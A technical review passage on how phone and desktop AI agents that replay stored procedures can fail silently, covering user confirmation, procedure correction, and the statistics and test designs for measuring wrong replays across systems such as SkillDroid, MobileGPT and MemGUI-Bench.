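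The documentation covers agents in which a model chooses the actions, not mechanical replay. If no model monitors the replay, the software has to mark the risky steps when it saves the procedure. Whether it asks the user to confirm also has to depend on the step about to run, not on the user's request. If the user asks to archive an email and the assistant is about to replay a deletion, a rule based on the request wouldn't trigger a confirmation, because archiving is harmless.

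The assistant shouldn't treat an old approval as permission for a new action. OpenAI accepts only the user's direct instructions as permission, so a recording of the user tapping "Confirm payment" wouldn't authorise the next payment.

In Microsoft's prerelease documentation, a computer-using agent that needs confirmation contacts a person named in its settings, who may not be the user. If that person didn't write the original request, the question has to include the request so that they can spot errors, such as an amount of 40 euros that should have been 25.

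Chen and colleagues, who built SkillDroid, suggest that silent execution may be appropriate when the assistant replays a procedure unchanged. For sensitive tasks, they suggest telling or asking the user when a model has to adapt a step or take over. This would catch some of the model's mistakes, but not a replay that runs smoothly with the wrong procedure or an old amount. The assistant needs to ask the user to confirm smooth replays in particular, because nothing else has raised a warning.

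### Correcting the procedure before saving it

Users can also help earlier, by fixing a procedure before the assistant saves it. The phone agent in *MobileGPT* (Lee, Wasi and colleagues, 2024) lets the user pause a run, go back to the screen where it went wrong and demonstrate the right action. The user can also change the part of the task the model chose, or the values it filled in.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 80 tasks in eight apps, with two instructions for each task, such as replying to two different people's posts. They ran the first instruction, repaired any mistakes themselves and saved the result. MobileGPT then completed 79 of the 80 second instructions. In a separate test without repairs, it completed 82.5% of the tasks the first time and the same share when it repeated them.

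In one case, MobileGPT was trying to recover a deleted email and found two "More options" buttons that looked the same. It chose the wrong one. After the researchers showed it the right button, it got the task right the next time.

A correction like this benefits every later replay. If it takes two minutes, it costs about 73 cents at 22 euros an hour, or 1.5 cents per use over 50 uses, while a confirmation costs 10 cents every time. The user is also more likely to notice a mistake while watching a first run than after approving the same task for weeks.

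But a correction can't prevent mistakes that arise only when the assistant reuses the procedure. It may pick the procedure for the wrong request, fill in the wrong amount or pay an account that has since changed. The one failure in the second round seems to have been of this kind, because the only model call that went wrong was filling in values. The test also didn't include requests that merely resembled a learned task, since every instruction in the second round was a variation on a task that MobileGPT had just learned.

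The 98.75% also depends on good repairs. The researchers checked every step, which most users won't do. In a separate study, 23 people tried the repair tools on errors that Lee and colleagues had planted, and rated the tools 64.6 out of 100 for usability. On average, they said they would accept an assistant that was right 84% of the time if they could repair its errors, compared with 96% if they couldn't. But they can repair only the errors they notice, so this tolerance may not extend to silent ones.

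MobileGPT's model can ask for confirmation before a risky action while it is working out a new task. A replay skips that stage, and Lee and colleagues don't explain whether MobileGPT asks again during a replay. Developers who want a confirmation at every payment should save the request as a step of the procedure.

### The case for asking less

Frequent questions can defeat the purpose of replay. SkillDroid's fastest replays took about 35 seconds. A question that takes 16 seconds to answer lengthens such a task by almost half, and the user can't walk away while it runs. One participant in the formative study by Zhou and colleagues said "I'd rather do it myself" about an agent that needs checking at every step.

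*PROCAGENT* (Zahid, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that watches through a camera as someone assembles furniture and interrupts when it detects a likely mistake. The paper argues that when people use an assistant by choice, a false interruption often does more harm than a missed mistake. People who find an assistant annoying can stop using it, and then it can't catch any mistakes.

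This is a good argument against confirming alarms but a weak one against confirming payments. Zahid and colleagues state it as a design principle and didn't measure the two downsides it weighs. Someone building a table may notice a crooked leg and fix it, but a payment to the wrong Ben leaves no such visible sign of the mistake. Even ProcAgent asks for a brief confirmation when what it detects doesn't match the expected order of steps, and Zahid and colleagues credit these confirmations with helping people follow that order.

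For small tasks, the assistant can state what it has understood and carry on ("Setting an alarm for 6:00"). Designers of voice assistants call this implicit confirmation. It costs the user less than explicit confirmation, where the assistant waits for an answer ("Set an alarm for 6:00?"). If reading the statement costs the user one cent and reveals half of the errors, it is worthwhile even for the alarm, where it prevents an average loss of two cents.

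An implicit confirmation works for an alarm because the user can still change the alarm afterward. For a payment, the confirmation has to appear while the user can still cancel. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking only after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". An app could hold each transfer for ten seconds while showing the recipient, the amount and a "Cancel" button. The user could then stop a wrong payment without having to approve every correct one.

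## How often do silent wrong replays happen, and how could that be measured?

Whether a confirmation is worth the interruption depends on how often replays go wrong. None of the evaluations of SkillDroid, EchoPath and DeltaReplay reports the rate of wrong-app or wrong-slot replays on the varied and sometimes ambiguous instructions people give in daily life.

### A rate from database queries

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, measured silent errors in a system that answers questions about a database of orders and support tickets. The system stores ten query templates with slots. A small model reads each question and either fills in a template or declines, in which case a reasoning model has to write the query from scratch. Weber and Taneja fixed the right answer to each question in advance, so they could count wrong answers that raised no error:

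| Questions | Asked | Answered from a template | Silently wrong | Share of template answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions in new words | 40 | 39 | 1 | 2.6% (plausible range 0.5–13.2%) |
| Questions written to be confusing | 80 | 50 | 13 | 26.0% (plausible range 15.9–39.6%) |

The single error in the first row came from a question about "product-category support tickets". The model chose the right template but entered "product-category" instead of "product", and the query returned 0 instead of 19.

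In 9 of the 13 other errors, the template was right but the value was wrong, although three of those values differed from the correct one only in capitalisation. In a later test, the model chose the right template, or rightly declined, in all 456 decisions, but it filled a slot wrongly in 51 of them. It often gave the last day of a month where the template needed the first day of the next.

Choosing the template became harder as the library grew. When the library had at least 20 templates and one was closely related to the question, the model accepted 18.8% of the questions that no template could answer. It accepted none of these questions when the library had fewer templates or no closely related one.

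These rates don't carry over directly to phones. The queries only read data, and Weber and Taneja wrote the questions themselves and warn that the 26% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. A phone might prevent some of these errors, since a menu may not offer "product-category" as a choice, but it also adds new ones, such as tapping the wrong row.

The AgentReuse test by Li and colleagues doesn't give a rate for phones either, because it covers only the decision to reuse a plan, not the values that go into it.

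*MobiAgent* (2025), which describes a phone agent with a version of AgentRR, makes the much stronger claim that wrongly reusing an action doesn't lead to an error in the final result. It argues that the wrong action opens an unexpected screen, so the screen check fails and the model takes over, usually by going back. This works when the agent has only opened the wrong menu. But when it replays the wrong procedure, every screen can match the recording, so the check doesn't fail. Going back also doesn't undo some actions, such as sending a message.

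### What 79 correct replays can show

SkillDroid's results look much better than those for database queries. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the first 15 of the 150 rounds built the library, and later rounds brought new values, looser wording and disturbances such as a revoked permission. The prewritten checkers gave these results:

| What happened in the round | Rounds | Correct result |
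|---|---|---|
| A replay ran to the end | 79 | 79 |
| A replay began, then fell back to the model | 29 | 22 |
| The model did the task without a replay | 42 | 27 |

The 79 out of 79 figure leaves out every replay that SkillDroid abandoned. Of the 108 rounds in which a replay began, 101 (93.5%) ended correctly.

The other seven may not have been silent, and the replay may not have caused them. In one, the model typed a wrong web address after taking over and ran out of steps trying to correct it. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 29 abandoned replays had started from the wrong procedure.

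The 22 successes after a fallback could also include errors that the checker missed. Suppose a replay saves an alarm for the wrong time, 7:30, and fails at a later step. The model then takes over and sets the correct alarm for 6:00. The checker finds the 6:00 alarm and passes the round, but the 7:30 alarm is still set.

Even for completed replays, 79 is a small number. The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with 79 correct replays, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

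$$(1-p)^{79} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/79} \approx 3.7\%$$

If 3.7% of replays went wrong, a run of 79 correct ones would still happen one time in 20.

The evidence on wrong slots is weaker still. Four of the 15 task types only flip a switch, so they can't reveal a wrong value. If 20 of the 79 completed replays were switch tasks, the other 59 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%.

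Chen and colleagues don't report a rate of wrong matches. In their discussion, they list how users should "repair incorrect matches" as an open design question. The technical limitations they describe are other problems, such as complicated forms, icons without text, and tasks that span several apps.

### Tests in which near-misses hardly arise

When Zhao and colleagues repeated their 159 tasks with EchoPath, it completed a similar share with each of three agents: 91.2% (145 tasks) with Codex, 92.8% with Claude Code and 87.3% with Kimi Code.

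Because the instructions hadn't changed, the library always contained a procedure that fit them exactly. With Codex, EchoPath found that procedure all 159 times, but this is little evidence of what would happen when a user asks for something slightly different.

Zhao and colleagues don't divide the 14 failures with Codex into silent and clean ones, so the rate of silent failures could be anywhere from zero to 8.8% of the runs. The 145 successes weren't all pure replays. Half of the runs used about 20,000 tokens or fewer, but some used more than 200,000, which suggests that the model did much of the task itself in those runs.

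DeltaReplay's evaluation can detect when a replay reuses an old value or makes a wrong tap. It can't measure how often the system would mistake one task for another, because Bai and colleagues used the benchmark's task labels to find related recordings.

### What MemGUI-Bench measures

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a memory benchmark, tested 11 phone agents on 128 tasks in 26 apps. Most of the tasks require an agent to carry facts from one screen or app to another. In one task, the agent has to find apartments, look up a company's address, work out the commute in a third app and record the results in a fourth.

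The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes, how many of the required facts it carries over correctly, and how much time and money it spends. It also gives each agent up to three attempts, to test whether the agent learns from failure. Agent-S2, which keeps a memory between attempts, completed 27.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 49.2% within three.

None of the listed measures counts how often an agent reused the wrong procedure or changed something it should have left alone. Allowing three attempts can also hide such errors, because the software restores the phone to a clean state before each new attempt. An agent that messages the wrong person on its first attempt and the right one on its second gets credit for the task, even though a user's phone would not be reset between attempts.

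The tasks would still be useful for measuring wrong replays. They come in 64 pairs with similar apps and demands but different requirements. A researcher could store the procedure from one task in a pair, give the agent the other task, and count how often it repeats a step that suits only the first.

### Why a success rate hides silent errors

Most of these evaluations report a success rate, which treats all failures alike. Here are two invented assistants, each with 1,000 tasks:

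| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 900 |
| Clean failure | 98 | 40 |
| Silent failure | 2 | 60 |
| **Success rate** | **90%** | **90%** |

Assistant A mostly costs its user some time. Assistant B leaves 30 times as many errors for the user to discover.

A replay can also achieve its goal but cause damage elsewhere, which a checker that tests only for the goal will miss. If the user asks to move Friday's meeting to 3 pm, a replay might create a new meeting at 3 pm and leave the old one in place.

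Leftovers from earlier tests can cause a similar mistake. SkillDroid's alarm checker looks for an alarm at the requested time, so an old alarm set for that time would pass the check. Chen and colleagues reset the phone between rounds by closing the app and returning to the home screen, but they don't say whether they also deleted old alarms.

Some tests use a model to decide whether a run succeeded. On MemGUI-Bench, the model bases its verdict on the agent's actions and screenshots. Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 256 runs. Their percentages imply that the model approved 63 runs, 11 of which the experts had marked as failures, and rejected 13 of the 65 runs the experts had marked as successes.

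Such a judge can rank agents whose success rates are far apart, but it can't measure how often a rare error happens. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replays are wrong and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates. It would reject about 9 of the 10 wrong replays, along with 198 of the 990 correct ones, so the measured error rate would be about 21% instead of 1%. The judge would probably do better on simple tasks like setting an alarm. But even if it rejected only 2% of the correct replays, those roughly 20 false alarms would outnumber the 10 real errors. The judge would be more useful for choosing which replays a person should inspect.

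### A test designed for wrong replays

A better test would store a set of procedures and then give the assistant new instructions, some of which fit and some of which are near-misses. Althoubi's experiment with code edits offers a model for this, because it fixed the correct result before any software ran. For phones and desktops, the test could work like this:

1. Record a few hundred procedures in many different apps.
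2. For each one, write instructions that it fits and near-misses that it doesn't. For some near-misses, leave the right procedure out of the library.
3. Write down the correct end state for each instruction, including what must not change.
4. Restore the device to the same starting state, give the assistant one instruction, and compare the whole device before and after.
5. Record whether a replay began, whether it fell back, and whether the result was correct, a clean failure or a silent failure.

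Suppose the stored procedure came from "Text Maria that I'm running late", and the contact list includes both Maria and Marie:

| New instruction | Correct end state | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Text Maria that I'm at the station" | One new text to Maria, with the new wording | Old value |
| "WhatsApp Maria that I'm running late" | One new WhatsApp message and no text | Wrong app |
| "Text Marie that I'm running late" | One new text to Marie and none to Maria | Wrong target |
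| "Draft a text to Maria saying I'm running late" | One draft and no sent message | Wrong procedure |

People should write the near-misses or take them from real requests. If the researchers chose them with the same similarity score the assistant uses for matching, the test would share the assistant's blind spots. Althoubi took a similar precaution in a separate test of a program that detects invalid commands, using tools independent of that program to confirm that each command was invalid.

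The comparison in step 4 should cover contacts, calendars, files, settings and anything sent from the device. To check what was sent, the researchers would need test accounts that receive the messages and payments. Some data, such as logs, changes without any action by the assistant. Leaving the device idle for a few minutes would show which changes to ignore.

Comparing the steps instead of the end state would miss many errors. Weber and Taneja designed a check that compares the steps of a stored procedure with those of a trusted run. It records which tools the software used and what kind of input each received, but not the values. By their analysis, the check couldn't have detected 11 of the 13 errors on the confusing questions.

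#### Which numbers to report

The main result would be the share of replays that fail silently, together with coverage:

$$\text{silent error rate} = \frac{\text{replays that caused a silent failure}}{\text{replays begun}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{replays begun}}{\text{instructions given}}$$

The number of silent errors and the share of tasks handled by replay (coverage) both matter, because an assistant can avoid every wrong replay by never replaying anything. Developers could run the test at several matching thresholds and show how many more silent errors occur as coverage increases. The count should include replays where the assistant later fell back to another method, since those replays may already have changed something.

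The errors also need weights for the harm they do. This invented comparison uses the earlier losses of 40 euros for a wrong payment and 2 euros for a wrong alarm:

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Replays begun, out of 1,000 instructions | 400 | 700 |
| Silent errors | 4 wrong payments | 21 wrong alarms |
| Silent error rate | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Total loss | 160 euros | 42 euros |

Assistant C has the lower error rate but does almost four times as much harm.

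Researchers should also report the results for near-misses separately. A test will overstate the error rate in daily use if it consists mostly of near-misses, and understate it if it has none. With Weber and Taneja's two rates, the overall rate would be 2.8% if 1% of the replays came from near-misses, 4.9% if 10% did, and 9.6% if 30% did. Estimating the rate for real users therefore also requires sampling their requests to find out how common near-misses are.

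### How many replays would be enough?

If a test finds no errors, the number of replays *n* needed to show that the error rate is below *p*, at the 95% level, is:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Error rate to rule out | Replays needed if none fails | Replays needed if one fails | Running time if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 44 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 4 hours |
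| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 38 hours |

The running times are based on a single device and 45 seconds per replay, the average for SkillDroid's completed replays. The machine time is modest, and most of the work would go into writing the instructions and defining their correct end states. An assistant that replays a stored procedure for only 40% of instructions would need about 7,500 instructions to produce 3,000 replays.

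The difference between a silent error rate of 1% and one of 0.1% matters to a regular user. Someone who relies on ten replays a day would get a silent error about every ten days at 1%, and about every 100 days at 0.1%.

The formula holds only if each replay is an independent trial. In practice, replays of the same procedure tend to fail together. If the software has saved an amount as fixed text, every later payment of a different amount will be wrong. In the extreme case, where each procedure is either always right or always wrong, the effective sample size is the number of procedures. SkillDroid's 79 correct replays came from at most 14 task types, since it never succeeded in creating a contact. With 14 faultless procedures, the upper limit on the error rate would be 19%, not 3.7%.

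The true figure is probably between these two. A test of 3,000 replays should therefore use many procedures a few times each rather than a few procedures hundreds of times. The margin of error should reflect this too. Althoubi calculated it for the command test by resampling whole tools, with all their commands, instead of individual commands.

### Measuring errors after release

No test can include every app and habit, so developers would also want to measure errors in ordinary use, where nobody has written down the right result in advance. Weber and Taneja write that a wrong value "returns a plausible number rather than an error".

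One proposed way to measure silent wrong replays is *shadow sampling*. For a sample of requests, the software runs both the stored procedure and the slower reasoning, lets only one of them take effect, and compares the results. This is easy for queries that only read a database, but an assistant can't pay a bill twice to compare the outcomes. It could instead run the second attempt on a copy of the app, or stop the model just before the final tap and compare the recipient and amount.

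#### When the two runs disagree

A difference between the two runs doesn't show which one is wrong. Weber and Taneja gave four models the same 42 questions three times each. The three queries a model wrote for a question weren't all identical for 38–74% of the questions, depending on the model, although differently written queries can return the same answer.

The model can also be wrong more often than the replay. In SkillDroid's experiment, the agent without memory appeared to finish 101 tasks, but 8 of those were wrong. Suppose a developer used that agent to audit 1,000 replays, 10 of which were wrong. If the agent appeared to finish every task and made errors at the same rate, it would disagree with about 78 of the 990 correct replays, and a person would have to separate these from the 10 real errors. A stronger model would wrongly flag fewer replays.

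Agreement between the replay and the model doesn't prove that the replay was right either. If the user always writes to Maria on WhatsApp but doesn't say so, both may use the ordinary text-message app. If a supplier has changed its bank account, both may pay the old one.

Audits also need many replays. Suppose a user makes 300 replays a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the software audits 5%. The chance that it audits any of the three wrong replays is about 14%, so a developer would have to combine results from many users. Weber and Taneja note that nobody has measured how many errors shadow sampling would detect at an error rate of 2.6%.

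#### What users undo

Users provide another signal when they delete a new alarm, change an amount or repeat a request in different words. But they also do these things after a correct replay, because they have changed their minds. If *e* is the error rate, *n* the share of errors that users notice and undo, and *c* the share of correct replays that they undo anyway, then:

$$\text{share of replays undone} = e\,n + (1-e)\,c$$

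The share of replays that users undo isn't enough to determine the error rate, because users also undo some correct replays. Suppose they undo half of the wrong replays and 2% of the correct ones. If 1% of replays are wrong, users undo about 2.5% of all replays. If the error rate doubles to 2%, that share rises only to about 3.0%. A sudden jump after an app update would still be a useful warning.

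A developer could run a randomised trial to separate errors from changes of mind. The ordinary agent, rather than replay, would handle a random share of the requests that match a stored procedure. Users should change their minds equally often in both groups, so a difference in how often they undo tasks would reflect the errors they notice. The trial would need about 14,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2.0% and 2.5%. A trial that tested only whether replay is at most five percentage points worse could miss the problem. Weber and Taneja point out that an error rate of 2.6% would easily pass such a test.

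User corrections are least informative about errors that users can't see or undo. Someone may notice a wrong alarm the same evening, but a payment to a supplier's old account may go unnoticed for weeks, and even then the user may not connect it with the assistant. For such payments, the supplier's record of payments received would be a better check than the user's activity in the app.
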